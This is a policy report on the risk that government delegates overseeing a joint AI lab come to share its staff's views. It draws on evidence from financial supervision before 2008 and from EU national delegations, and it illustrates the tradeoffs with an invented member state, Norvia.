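# Cognitive capture of government delegates to a joint AI lab, and how to guard against it

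## What cognitive capture is, and who would be exposed to it in a joint AI lab

Cognitive capture happens when people who oversee an expert organisation come to see its work as its staff do. Through ordinary contact, without bribes or threats, they adopt the staff's priorities, estimates of risk and ways of framing problems. Some writers call this cultural capture. The idea comes from the study of financial regulation, but it could apply wherever overseers know much less than the people they oversee and spend a lot of time with them.

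A joint AI lab would meet both conditions. It develops advanced AI under the ownership or direction of several governments, each of which would want its own people there to oversee the work. If these people adopt the staff's view, their government loses its independent judgment of the lab and probably does not notice, because it still receives their reports. A government can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it keeps its people away from the staff for fear of capture, they will understand too little to oversee anything, or will dismiss things the staff are right about.

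### Material, informational and cognitive capture

The older literature on capture mostly concerns gain. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run for their own benefit. Material capture means that an overseer favours the people she oversees because she profits from it, for example through money or a later job. She need not break any law. A bank examiner who hopes to work for the bank in three years has a reason to be agreeable now, and she may know that this is why she lets a matter drop.

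Informational capture can happen even to an overseer who wants nothing from the people she oversees. She sees only the evidence they supply, and she reaches their conclusions because it supports no others. Willem Buiter, an economist and former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, described a case of this in the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013). He complained that rules on how much capital a bank must hold rely on risk ratings from the bank's own internal models. A supervisor assessing whether the bank is safe therefore starts from a number that the bank produced by a method outsiders cannot see. Buiter called such requirements pointless and wanted regulators to place "no reliance on information that's private to the regulated entity". He worked for a large bank at the time, but he also wanted banks to hold much more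 capital, so he was hardly arguing in its interest.

Buiter also brought cognitive capture into the debate, in a paper for the Kansas City Fed's 2008 conference that accused the Federal Reserve of it. He defined it as officials taking in, as if by osmosis, the aims, interests and picture of reality of the industry they are supposed to supervise, without being bought or blackmailed. In the 2013 interview, he restated this as a regulator absorbing, through social and other contact, the views, fears and opinions of those she regulates, so that her capacity for independent judgment disappears or at least suffers.

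The 2013 wording is more useful for delegates to a joint lab. The 2008 definition depends on whose interests the officials serve, so it assumes an industry whose interests are opposed to the public's. But governments would own a joint lab, and its staff might have no shareholders to please and might care about safety as much as any delegate does. The 2013 wording depends on whether the overseer can still judge for herself, and she can lose that ability even when everyone means well.

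It also distinguishes agreement from capture. When a delegate arrives sceptical and comes to share the staff's opinion, the neutral word for the change is drift. Some drift is justified learning, meaning that the evidence she has seen would have changed the opinion of any competent person with no ties to the staff in the same way. An overseer who never changes her mind in response to experts is no better protected against error than a captured one, though her errors will be different.

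The three forms call for different defences. Material capture leaves traces in bank accounts and employment contracts, and a government can forbid gifts or impose a cooling-off period after the posting, during which a former delegate may not work for the lab. A second source, such as raw data or an outside test, can counter informational capture. Neither defence prevents cognitive capture, because an officer who has no prospect of a job at the lab and can open every file can still interpret the files the way the people she works beside do.

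The forms of capture also reinforce one another. An overseer who has come to trust the staff stops asking for raw data and so becomes dependent on their summaries. Putting people on site, close to the work, for a long time is the obvious remedy for informational capture, but it also creates the contact through which cognitive capture happens. Much of the difficulty in designing a delegation comes from this tradeoff.

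Buiter suggested redundancy as a safeguard. He had once criticised the American practice of having several agencies supervise the same banks, but by 2013 he had changed his mind, because one of several regulators is likely to see a problem the others miss. A joint lab would have some of this redundancy, since each member government sends its own people. How much it helps depends on whether they form their views separately. Officers from a dozen countries who hear the same briefings and eat in the same canteen may well come to think alike.

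### What a delegate does

In this report, a delegate is a person whom a member government appoints to represent it in overseeing the lab. Some delegates would sit on the lab's governing council and vote on matters such as the budget or whether to begin a large training run. Others would be resident officers, who work at the lab's site. Both kinds would report to their home government, which diplomats call the capital, and carry its instructions back to the lab.

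Delegates first learn nearly everything they vote on or report from the staff. When the lab proposes to train a more powerful model, the staff design the training run, choose and run the tests for dangerous abilities, and write the paper that explains the results. To check that paper, a delegate would need access to the model, her own computing power, colleagues able to devise different tests, and several weeks. She is likely to have only the paper and an hour of questions. A bank examiner can compare one bank with a dozen similar ones, but a lab that works on new kinds of system has few comparators, and its staff may be the only people who have seen a given system. Companies with similar systems keep much of what they know to themselves.

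Officials in the capital know the lab mainly through their delegates, so their instructions are a weaker safeguard than they seem. They base the instructions largely on what the delegate has written, in terms she picked up at the lab. A captured delegate may therefore receive orders that agree with her and mistake them for independent confirmation.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Joint labs of this kind are still mostly proposals. The closest to existing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which European leaders launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than a university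 can provide.

The founders put the starting resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, have pledged €800 million over five years. Part of this is computing capacity and engineering help, according to *Polska rusza do wyścigu o sztuczną inteligencję. Powstanie europejskie super laboratorium* in the Polish daily Super Express. The states plan to give the lab 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers (a GPU is the type of processor developers use to train AI), which equals roughly 11,400 GPUs running day and night. According to the Polish article, however, the states are still examining this possibility.

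EFAI's founders want the research lab to go beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Super Express lists models that represent the physical world, new machine learning methods, and the use of AI to speed up scientific discovery among its planned research areas. Nobody has announced that the lab will train the most powerful general systems, so the worry that a council will too readily approve a dangerous training run applies only in part. The lab's commitment to open science should also weaken informational capture, because outside scientists will be able to read and criticise what it publishes. But they will see much less of how it allocates computing power or why it drops a line of research.

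The lab is to have two legal bodies. Its shareholder will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). An EDIC lets at least three EU states invest together in a digital project too large for any one of them, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Un Français aux commandes d'une nouvelle infrastructure numérique européenne* explains. The second body will run the lab. At the launch, the founders were still preparing both, with operations planned for 2027. A science and innovation advisory committee already has its first members, including Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. The committee will help choose the lab's leaders and set its first lines of research. Its members serve as experts, not as delegates.

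The launch settled which states take part and what legal form they will use. It left the statutes of two bodies that did not yet exist to determine who will speak for each state, what vote they will have, and what right they will have to see unpublished work. EU law requires every EDIC to have an assembly of members that takes the decisions and appoints a director. The Digital Commons EDIC, which five of the seven EFAI founders set up in October 2025 for open-source software and shared digital infrastructure, gives an idea of who sits in such an assembly. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Sovranità digitale, il Digital Commons Edic entra nel vivo* names the chief information officer of the Dutch central government as chair, and a state secretary in the German digital ministry and a senior aide to an Italian undersecretary as vice-chairs. The assembly approved the consortium's director unanimously.

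All three have demanding jobs at home. If EFAI follows the same pattern, its state representatives will be officials who meet occasionally in the assembly of a consortium that owns the lab, a step removed from the researchers. They would be unlikely to suffer cognitive capture but fairly likely to suffer informational capture, because most of what they know would come from the lab's management. These risks would change if the statutes also allowed states to post people at the lab.

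EFAI probably grew out of an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, the European Frontier AI Initiative. In January, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) put that plan's expected launch in late March, and MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed some of the same research priorities for it. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, urged its founders to put both technical and political people on the board and to move away from decisions by consensus. Technical members would rely less on the staff's explanations, but they would come from the same small profession as the staff and might share its assumptions before joining.

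### Labs that exist only as proposals

Other proposed labs would have higher stakes. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls for a European lab modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, about thirty times EFAI's starting resources. It also suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology, so some governments' delegates would presumably see more than others'.

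The most ambitious proposal comes from Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They worry about a race in which the loser faces annihilation and may attack before the race is over. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so the two powers could end the race by sharing their best models, but neither could trust the other not to keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint lab with enough funding to stay the best in the world. The lab would build one base model, adapt it separately for each country, and divide the computing power for running it about equally between them.

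Goldstein and Salib do not discuss a governing council or delegates, but their argument depends heavily on somebody's judgment. Each government must remain convinced that the joint lab is ahead of everything its rival might be hiding, and the people best placed to assure it of this would be those it had sent there. If Washington suspected that its representatives had adopted the lab's high opinion of itself, it would have little reason to trust their reassurance.

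The remaining proposals fall between these in ambition. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a policy brief in which Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle call for a public-private frontier lab for European states and middle powers such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Their model is Airbus, which European governments built up because no single European company could match Boeing. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, explores how to design such an institution. It compares the lab with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project" and considers how to protect the lab's secrets and how the lab should respond if its research uncovers a global threat. Its model for governance is the Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, where scientists handle the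 deadliest pathogens. The comparison suits a lab that treats its own products as hazardous. It also implies tight limits on who may enter and what they may take out, and the tighter those limits are, the more a government depends on the few delegates it has inside.

### An invented example

This report uses an invented country, Norvia, to make the choices concrete. Norvia is one of twelve governments that own a joint lab with about 800 staff. Unlike EFAI, this lab trains very powerful general models. Each government has one vote on the council. Norvia's council delegate is a senior civil servant who lives in the capital and travels to six meetings a year. Four resident officers work at the lab. The evaluations officer sits with the team that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the other three follow computing, security, and budget and legal matters. All four arrived in the same month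 for a fixed three-year tour. They report to three officials at home, none of whom has worked in an AI lab.

Eighteen months in, the staff ask the council to shorten the testing before each large training run from six weeks to two. The evaluations officer thought six weeks was too short when she arrived, but she now recommends approving the change. The council delegate, who has no other technical adviser on the question, votes for it.

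The officer may hope that the testing team will hire her when her tour ends, which would be material capture. The team may have shown her only the tests that still work well in two weeks, which would be informational capture. Or she may have seen everything and come to feel that six weeks is excessive after a year and a half among people who think so, which would be cognitive capture. It is also possible that the last four weeks really did repeat the first two. That would be justified learning, because she would be right and any competent outsider with the same data would agree. She could send the capital the same report in all four cases, and the three officials there have little else to go on.

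## The case of financial regulators before 2008

Norvia's three officials would not be the first to face this problem. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, economists and lawyers asked why American bank supervisors, some of whom had worked inside the banks for years, had let the banks take such large risks. Some blamed cognitive capture, and bank supervision has been the standard example ever since. Before spending money and effort to protect its delegates, a government should know how strong that example is.

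### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

The crisis began in August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their assets. Banks became reluctant to lend to one another except for short periods, and central banks stepped in with emergency loans. A year later, Buiter (2008) compared how three central banks had coped in *Central banks and financial crises*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He thought the Bank of England had handled the immediate emergency worst. He ranked the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, last on keeping the economy stable and on preventing the next crisis.

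Buiter's explanation starts with the fact that the Fed supervised banks, while the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England did not. Fed officials therefore had a relationship with the industry that officials at the other two lacked. Buiter then searched the Fed's emergency measures for cases where it had given banks more than the emergency required.

Buiter's best example concerns collateral. In March 2008 the Fed offered to lend up to $200 billion of government securities, for 28 days at a time, to primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with it. The dealers could turn these securities into cash. In return they handed over riskier ones, including mortgage securities that were hard to sell. The Fed let the dealer's clearing bank, which acts as the dealer's agent, value this collateral, then applied its usual discount to the bank's figure. Buiter expected the dealer and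 its clearing bank to overvalue poor securities together. The Fed could then lose money, and dealers would learn that they could take reckless risks and pass on the losses. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care to avoid a loss when they are protected from it. Five days later the Fed opened a second lending facility that used the same method of valuation.

In the same week the Fed lent $29 billion to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, which JPMorgan Chase was taking over. The loan was secured on $30 billion of Bear's worst assets, and JPMorgan would bear only the first $1 billion of any losses. Bear's shareholders received $10 a share. Buiter would have liked the authorities to take control of the firm, dismiss its top managers and pay its shareholders only after everyone else with a claim on it. He also objected to a cut in the premium that banks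 pay for emergency loans, from one percentage point above the Fed's main interest rate to a quarter of a point. He thought the cut saved no bank and only moved money from taxpayers to the shareholders of banks that could have borrowed anyway.

The Fed also lowered its main rate by 3.25 percentage points in less than a year, including 0.75 points at an unscheduled meeting on 21 January 2008. The only news Buiter could find to explain the timing was a fall in European share prices on a day when the American market was closed. The French bank Société Générale may have caused that fall by selling off a rogue trader's positions, and the Fed apparently did not know about the sales. Buiter saw the same reflex in the rate cuts of 1998, which followed the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

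He inferred from these decisions that the Fed had been captured. Each time, he argued, it had a better option that it could have recognised without hindsight, and each time its choice favoured the financial industry. He concluded that the Fed "listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears". In his account, bankers described their pain, explained what it would do to the wider economy and said what the Fed should do about it, and officials who had come to share their fears did as they asked.

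Several facts in Buiter's own paper weaken this inference. He notes that valuation by the clearing bank was apparently normal in the Fed's dealings with primary dealers, so officials in a hurry may just have followed routine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not the Fed, supervised Bear Stearns. The Fed also could not have closed the firm in the way he preferred, because nobody had that legal power over an investment bank until Congress created it in 2010.

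The comparison with Europe is a bigger problem for the view that the Fed favoured banks because it supervised them. The ECB supervised no banks, yet Buiter suspected that it too accepted poor securities at generous prices. It refused to publish its valuations, and there was persistent talk in the markets that Spanish, Irish and Dutch banks were taking advantage. If Buiter was right, supervision can explain only part of what the Fed did.

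Buiter acknowledged that an interest rate cut that lifts share prices does not show that the Fed wanted to lift them, since falling shares reduce spending and may also warn of a coming recession. He thought the cuts went further than either reason could justify, but this was his own judgment of the record. In the paper that made the charge of capture famous, he also attributed the Fed's poor results to other causes, including fear of political interference and six technical errors, such as watching a measure of inflation that leaves out food and energy.

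### Blinder's reply, and what happened next

At the conference, Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, likened Buiter's criticisms to unguided missiles, according to press reports collected in Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath at Jackson Hole* (2008). Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who had been the Fed's vice chairman in the 1990s, gave the formal reply. His *Central Banks and Financial Crises* (2008) summarized Buiter's accusation as being that the Fed was both too soft-hearted and extremely muddled. Blinder granted that there was "a valid point" in the warning about listening to markets, but he still gave the Fed high marks.

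He answered the moral hazard argument with a story, which Credit Writedowns' *Ben Bernanke* (2008) reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. A Dutch boy sees a leak in a dike and is about to plug it with his finger when he remembers his lesson on moral hazard. He reflects that the builders did a terrible job and that the people behind the dike should never have lived on a floodplain. He walks on, the dike bursts, and everyone drowns, including him. In the version that Blinder said was going around the Fed, the boy keeps his finger in the hole until help arrives, and the foolish people are saved.

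Buiter praised the Fed for lending more widely and for longer, and he complained about the terms. The story is a good answer to anyone who wanted the Fed to do nothing, but it doesn't answer his complaint, because the Fed could have contained the crisis and still made the firms responsible for it pay.

Buiter also underestimated the enormous damage that followed when financial firms sold assets and paid down debt. He had counted the Fed's overestimating this damage among its technical errors, and had accused Wall Street of exaggerating it to get help. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the day after the date on his revised paper, and by the end of the year the Fed had cut its main rate almost to zero.

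So on this question the bankers were nearer the truth than their critic, and an official who came to believe them might well have had good reason to change her mind. The Fed's records also suggest that too few officials were worried. The economist Brad DeLong, writing in Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts*, found only five participants in that year's meetings who seemed to him to broadly understand the situation. This does not fit well with the idea that the Fed had absorbed Wall Street's panic.

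A defender of the capture theory could reply, perhaps correctly, that the Fed had instead absorbed Wall Street's earlier complacency. But a theory that can explain both too much alarm and too little is hard to refute. Buiter's complaint about collateral has held up better than the rest of his case. It does not depend on how bad the crisis became, since a lender takes a needless risk whenever it lets the borrower's agent value the security.

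### The decisions that Kwak explains by culture

While Buiter concentrated on how the Fed responded to the crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak looked at the two decades before it, when several American agencies loosened the rules for banks. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) begins with a lawsuit over credit card fees. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging late fees that her state's law did not allow. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the interest rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because those rules suited it. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the agency seemed to have acted because of the lawsuit, but still ruled for Citibank.

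In 2003 the OCC proposed to override more state law. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan. The agency adjusted some details but kept the core of the plan.

Kwak's other examples involve several agencies. The Fed declined to check whether nonbank mortgage lenders owned by bank holding companies were obeying consumer protection law. The four main banking agencies lowered the capital that banks had to hold against securities built from loans. In 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks calculate their capital with their own models, and it hardly used the new oversight powers it received in exchange. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), whose budget came from fees paid by the firms it supervised, allowed the lender IndyMac to backdate an injection of capital to make itself look sounder than it was.

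Kwak traces much of this to officials who identified with bankers, looked up to them and moved in the same circles. Before 2010 no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so people who cared most about customers had little reason to become bank supervisors. Supervisors tended to think of themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system. Finance was also rich and glamorous, and it had the support of Nobel laureates. Kwak describes a supervisor choosing how to calculate the capital a bank needs. The old international rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was a statistical model that she might not be able to follow but that famous economists recommended. She would understandably choose the model, and a delegate to an AI lab would often be in her position.

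Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when the new consumer protection bureau sent a team to visit a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a person he took for one of the visitors. The person, an official of the bank's regular regulator who worked on site, replied, "No, I'm one of you." The remark shows that this official identified with the bank, but not whether the official's supervision suffered or whether the feeling had grown during the posting.

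Kwak acknowledges that a bad outcome does not show that a policy was bad when officials chose it, and that reasonable people defended most of these decisions. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules, for example, might have made credit cheaper. He finds some decisions much harder to defend, such as the backdating at IndyMac. IndyMac is the clearest harm in his account, but it is poor evidence for cultural capture. It is the case that material capture explains best, because an agency that lives on fees has a financial reason to please the firms that pay them.

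He concedes that "in most cases it will be impossible to prove" that culture decided the outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs and an experiment that could separate them is impractical with real regulators. He does not claim that culture was the main cause. He notes that people have always been swayed by friends and prestige, so these influences cannot by themselves explain why regulation loosened when it did. He suggests that they grew stronger because finance became more complex and better paid, invented products that no existing rule covered, and spent more on lobbying.

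Kwak compares financial regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also regulates industries that know more than it does, yet is often cited by scholars as an agency that industry has not captured. Kwak's explanation is that people who want to protect the environment apply to work there. That is probably right, but like his point about who became bank supervisors, it concerns what officials believed before they took the job. A government that watched only for changes of opinion during a posting would miss an official who already agreed with the industry when she arrived.

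### Testimony from inside the New York Fed

Most of this evidence comes from outsiders who inferred officials' thinking from their decisions. An exception is a review commissioned in 2009 by William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised many of the largest banks. He wanted to know what its supervisors had missed. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, and Christopher McCurdy of the New York Fed carried out the review and interviewed people who worked there, mainly on bank supervision.

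Beim and McCurdy found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. They also found a good deal of fear inside the New York Fed. Staff hesitated to contradict their bosses or to speak before they knew what their bosses thought. Managers worked by consensus, and strong findings grew weaker as they passed up the hierarchy.

One supervisor told Beim's team about seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim put the remark in a footnote and later said that senior officials had asked him to remove it and he had refused. The remark became widely known in 2014 through reporting on Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had dismissed.

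The three weeks are one person's recollection, from an interview held after a disaster, when everybody was looking for an explanation, though people often quote the figure as if Beim and McCurdy had measured it. If the recollection is accurate, it is a little awkward for Buiter's theory, because osmosis sounds slow. Three weeks is hardly long enough to absorb a bank's view of the world, but it is long enough to notice how one's new colleagues treat the bank and to start doing the same. In that case newcomers would have learned deference mainly from other supervisors, and replacing supervisors one at a time would do little good.

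Fear of speaking up is also distinct from capture. A captured supervisor sees no problem, while a frightened one sees it and keeps quiet, so their superiors receive the same reassuring memo in either case. The amount of criticism the interviewers heard suggests that many supervisors had kept their own judgment but lacked a safe way to use it.

Beim and McCurdy's recommendations mostly address this second problem. They wanted the New York Fed to hire people with the expertise and courage to challenge banks, to expect staff to voice disagreement, and to reward them for it. These measures would help less with supervisors who had sincerely adopted the banks' view, since they would have no disagreement to voice.

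### The IMF's examination of itself

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a useful comparison because its economists did not work inside banks. They visit each member country, usually once a year, and report on its economy. In the years before the crisis, they assessed the United States and Britain favorably and praised the financial innovation that later caused serious trouble. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Fund's board rather than its managers, published a study of how this had happened between 2004 and 2007.

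The evaluators blamed groupthink among economists with similar training, who shared an untested assumption that a major financial crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. They also used the term intellectual capture. Fund staff felt uncomfortable challenging the American and British authorities, who had better data about their own banks and many highly qualified economists. The evaluators thought that staff had sometimes been in awe of them. Some staff also doubted that their managers would support them in an argument with a large member state, so they toned down their criticism.

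Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's chief economist, dissented at the 2005 Jackson Hole conference, arguing that recent changes in finance had made the system less stable. Kwak recounts that the Fed's vice chairman, Donald Kohn, and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers strongly criticised him, and that the Fed did not change its policy. The evaluators found that his warning had little effect on the Fund's own work either.

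An institution examining its own failure may prefer to blame groupthink, because that blames nobody in particular. Still, the evaluators could read internal documents and interview staff, and their findings were unflattering. They also found deference without daily contact. Economists who visited for a couple of weeks deferred to the authorities because the authorities seemed to know more. A council delegate who visits a lab six times a year could do the same. But staff may also defer to large member states to protect their careers, as when they soften criticism of the United States, the Fund's largest shareholder.

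### Other ways to explain the same decisions

The most serious of several simpler alternatives to cognitive capture is that regulators went easy on banks out of sincere belief. Many officials thought that free financial markets served the public, and had thought so before they supervised a bank. Kwak notes that from Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents who wanted less regulation could appoint people who agreed with them. Academic finance seemed to support the idea, and well-funded think tanks promoted it. Kwak replies that sincere belief doesn't explain why regulators accepted these ideas unusually readily when other informed people disputed them at the time. He may be right, but then the two explanations differ only on where the belief came from, and the regulators' decisions would look the same under either.

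Politicians can also get their way without changing any regulator's mind. Legislators control agencies' powers and often their budgets, and they can make trouble for an agency that upsets an important industry. Buiter thought fear of losing its limited independence made the Fed too quick to react to signs of economic weakness. If this explanation is right, we would expect regulators to have complied in public while doubting in private, and interviews and internal memos could in principle reveal those doubts. The hope of a later job in banking, or dependence on banks' fees, would produce the same compliance.

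Some regulators may have lacked the power to act. Under the law, the Fed had to concentrate on the safety of the banks within a large financial group and rely on other agencies to oversee the rest of the group, and no federal regulator had enough authority to deal with risks to the financial system as a whole. These limits excuse a good deal, but not the Fed's failure to examine mortgage lenders, which was its own decision. Kwak thinks that decision contradicted a 1994 consumer protection law, whose scope depended on the type of loan, not the type of lender. A lack of legal power also cannot explain why the SEC neglected the powers it gained in 2004.

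That leaves plain error, which Buiter himself blamed for part of the Fed's record. Error could explain why the emergency measures he criticised all helped the banks, because honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the banks only if officials make them independently. Officials who all use the same faulty economic model will be wrong in the same direction, even if they have no contact with bankers. Buiter thought all three central banks he studied, including two that did not supervise banks, were too eager to blame rising inflation on food and fuel prices beyond their control.

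These accounts can all be partly true, and several may apply to the same person. A supervisor might arrive believing in free markets, find that her colleagues agree, hear from Congress that she should not be difficult, and hope to work for a bank one day. Each influence would make the others easier to accept. Kwak makes the related point that favouring an industry for the sake of one's career is more comfortable if one also believes that the industry does good.

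### When an allegation of capture is justified

Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited partly because they thought scholars alleged capture too easily. They count regulation as captured only if the industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

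Carpenter and Moss derive a test from their definition of capture. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could disprove. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

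Buiter's case for the collateral arrangement meets the first requirement fairly well, because he states a standard for sound lending that readers can dispute. It does less well on the others. He says that Wall Street pleaded for large rate cuts and generous loans, but he does not document who asked for what, or show that the Fed would have chosen otherwise without the pleading. Kwak has even more trouble with the public interest, since he accepts that most of the loosening could reasonably be defended at the time. He also acknowledges that cultural capture need not count as capture in the volume's strict sense.

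Cognitive capture can hardly meet the requirement about intent, because officials can absorb an outlook that nobody tried to give them. The staff of a joint lab might want only to explain their work well, and a delegate could still end up unable to judge it for herself. The test is therefore sound for making accusations but poorly suited to deciding on precautions. A government can ask its delegates to write down their views without first proving that anybody has captured them.

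Kevin Young, a political scientist, applied a similar discipline to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which critics often call captured. The committee brings together central bankers and supervisors from several countries to agree on how much capital banks should hold. Its second set of standards, published in 2004, let large banks use their own estimates of risk, the practice Buiter later called pointless. Banks had lobbied the committee heavily, and many writers treated the result as proof that the banks controlled it.

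In a 2012 study, Young compared the banks' lobbying with what the committee decided. The banks had unusually good access and sometimes got an important change, but the committee turned them down on other points. For example, it let banks estimate the risk of individual loans but did not let them use their own models to set the capital for an entire loan portfolio, which large banks had wanted to do. Young concluded that the banks' influence was real but depended on the circumstances, and that access alone is not evidence of capture.

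Young's method suits material and informational influence better than the cognitive kind. It detects cases in which banks asked for something and the committee gave way. It would miss an assumption that bankers and supervisors already shared, such as the idea that regulation of a bank should start from the bank's own measurements, because nobody would have needed to lobby for it. Still, Young's result is a reason not to infer influence from the number of meetings. Norvia's government would learn very little about its evaluations officer's judgment from the fact that she has lunch with the testing team every day.

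### What the case establishes

The decisions are on record. Agencies loosened rules despite strong objections, the SEC left important powers almost unused, and the Fed accepted valuations from the borrowers' own agents. Supervisors at the New York Fed described deference to banks and fear of their own managers, and the IMF's evaluators found that staff had held back when dealing with authorities they admired. Both accounts came after the crisis, which may have influenced them, but they are similar despite coming from institutions with different jobs.

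The idea that contact with bankers changed the supervisors' minds is a plausible inference. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator after the crisis broke, thought supervisors tended to solve problems alongside a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules on it. But officials could have made the same decisions because they had always believed in free markets, were following political signals, or were mistaken along with most of their profession. Nobody can now tell how much each contributed, because that would require a record of what individual supervisors thought of their banks when they arrived and what they had seen by the time they changed their minds. Buiter, Kwak and Beim had no such record.

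## What happens to national delegates in other international bodies

A delegate to a joint AI lab would work with an institution that her government partly owns, among people other governments sent for the same purpose, whereas a bank examiner works for an agency of her own country and oversees a private firm. Diplomats and civil servants have held posts similar to the delegate's since the 1940s. Nobody recorded what American bank supervisors thought when they started work, but political scientists have asked a fair number of the diplomats and civil servants in these posts what they believe, and one team compared the same people's answers six years apart.

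### Permanent representatives in Brussels

Each member state of the European Union (EU) keeps a permanent representation in Brussels, roughly an embassy to the EU. Its head and deputy head each sit on one of two committees called Coreper, where they negotiate for their governments and prepare the decisions of national ministers. The 27 deputies usually meet at least once a week, according to the Council of the European Union's *Coreper I*, so they probably often see more of one another than of the ministers they represent.

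Officials at home have long complained that permanent representatives become spokesmen for Brussels. Ministry officials in Bonn liked to call the *Ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative) the *Ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor).

Part of the complaint comes from the job itself, because a representative has to tell her capital which of its demands the other governments will never accept. To a ministry that has spent months on a demand, this sounds like disloyalty, even when she is right. Jeffrey Lewis, an American political scientist who interviewed members of Coreper, found that they trusted one another, helped colleagues who were in trouble at home, and looked for agreement even when they could have outvoted someone. He thought they had become loyal to the group while remaining loyal to their countries. They also had a good deal of influence over their own instructions.

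Below Coreper, national officials go through draft laws in specialised working groups. In *Multiple Embeddedness and Socialization in Europe*, Jan Beyers analysed interviews with people who sat in these groups when the Union had twelve members. One sample was 123 officials from all the member states who worked on European business full time. The other was 95 Belgians, of whom 30 worked on it full time and 65 came from home ministries for occasional meetings. Each of them rated nine statements about how an official should behave in a working group, on a scale from 1 to 6. Five described a European role, such as looking for common objectives or strengthening the European institutions, and four described a national role, such as defending the country's position.

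If contact changes loyalties, the officials who had served longest, met most often and given the most time to the groups should have scored higher on the European role. Beyers found no consistent pattern, though a few results did point that way. For example, Belgians who had started before 1986 identified somewhat less with the national role than those who had started later.

Officials' home countries mattered more. Officials from countries whose elites were pro-European tended to see their own role as European. Those from Britain, Ireland and Denmark were the least likely to do so, although these countries had joined earlier than Greece, Spain and Portugal.

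Beyers also found that officials who thought badly of their own government's coordination were more willing to take on the European role, and that this was clearest among the Belgians who attended the fewest meetings. Many Belgian negotiators worked without detailed instructions. One said that in practice his only standing order was to do whatever seemed appropriate, help Europe make better decisions and make no enemies. Almost all of them thought it right to follow the Commission, the EU's executive, because its ideas usually suited Belgium.

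This may be his most useful finding for a joint lab. A delegate without clear instructions is likely to take her position from whoever has thought hardest about the question, which at the lab would be the staff. Norvia's three officials could easily leave their evaluations officer in the same situation as the Belgians.

Beyers interviewed each person once, so he could not see what anyone had thought before going to Brussels. His respondents had been attending working groups for about ten years on average. If opinions change mainly in the first months of a posting, as the New York Fed supervisor's story of capture within three weeks suggests, the change would have ended long before the interviews. The Belgians may have had little to change in any case, since people in Belgium had taken European integration for granted for decades.

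Beyers notes that Belgium calls its diplomats home after two postings abroad, partly so that they do not "go native". It makes an exception for its ambassadors to the EU, who stay much longer.

### Officials on loan to the European Commission

Resident officers at a joint lab would resemble another group in Brussels, the seconded national experts. These are civil servants whom governments lend to the Commission for up to four years. They work in its departments almost as permanent staff do, but their own governments still pay them, and most expect to return to their old ministries. People in Brussels have worried that governments use them as Trojan horses. Their pay and career prospects give them reasons to stay loyal to their governments.

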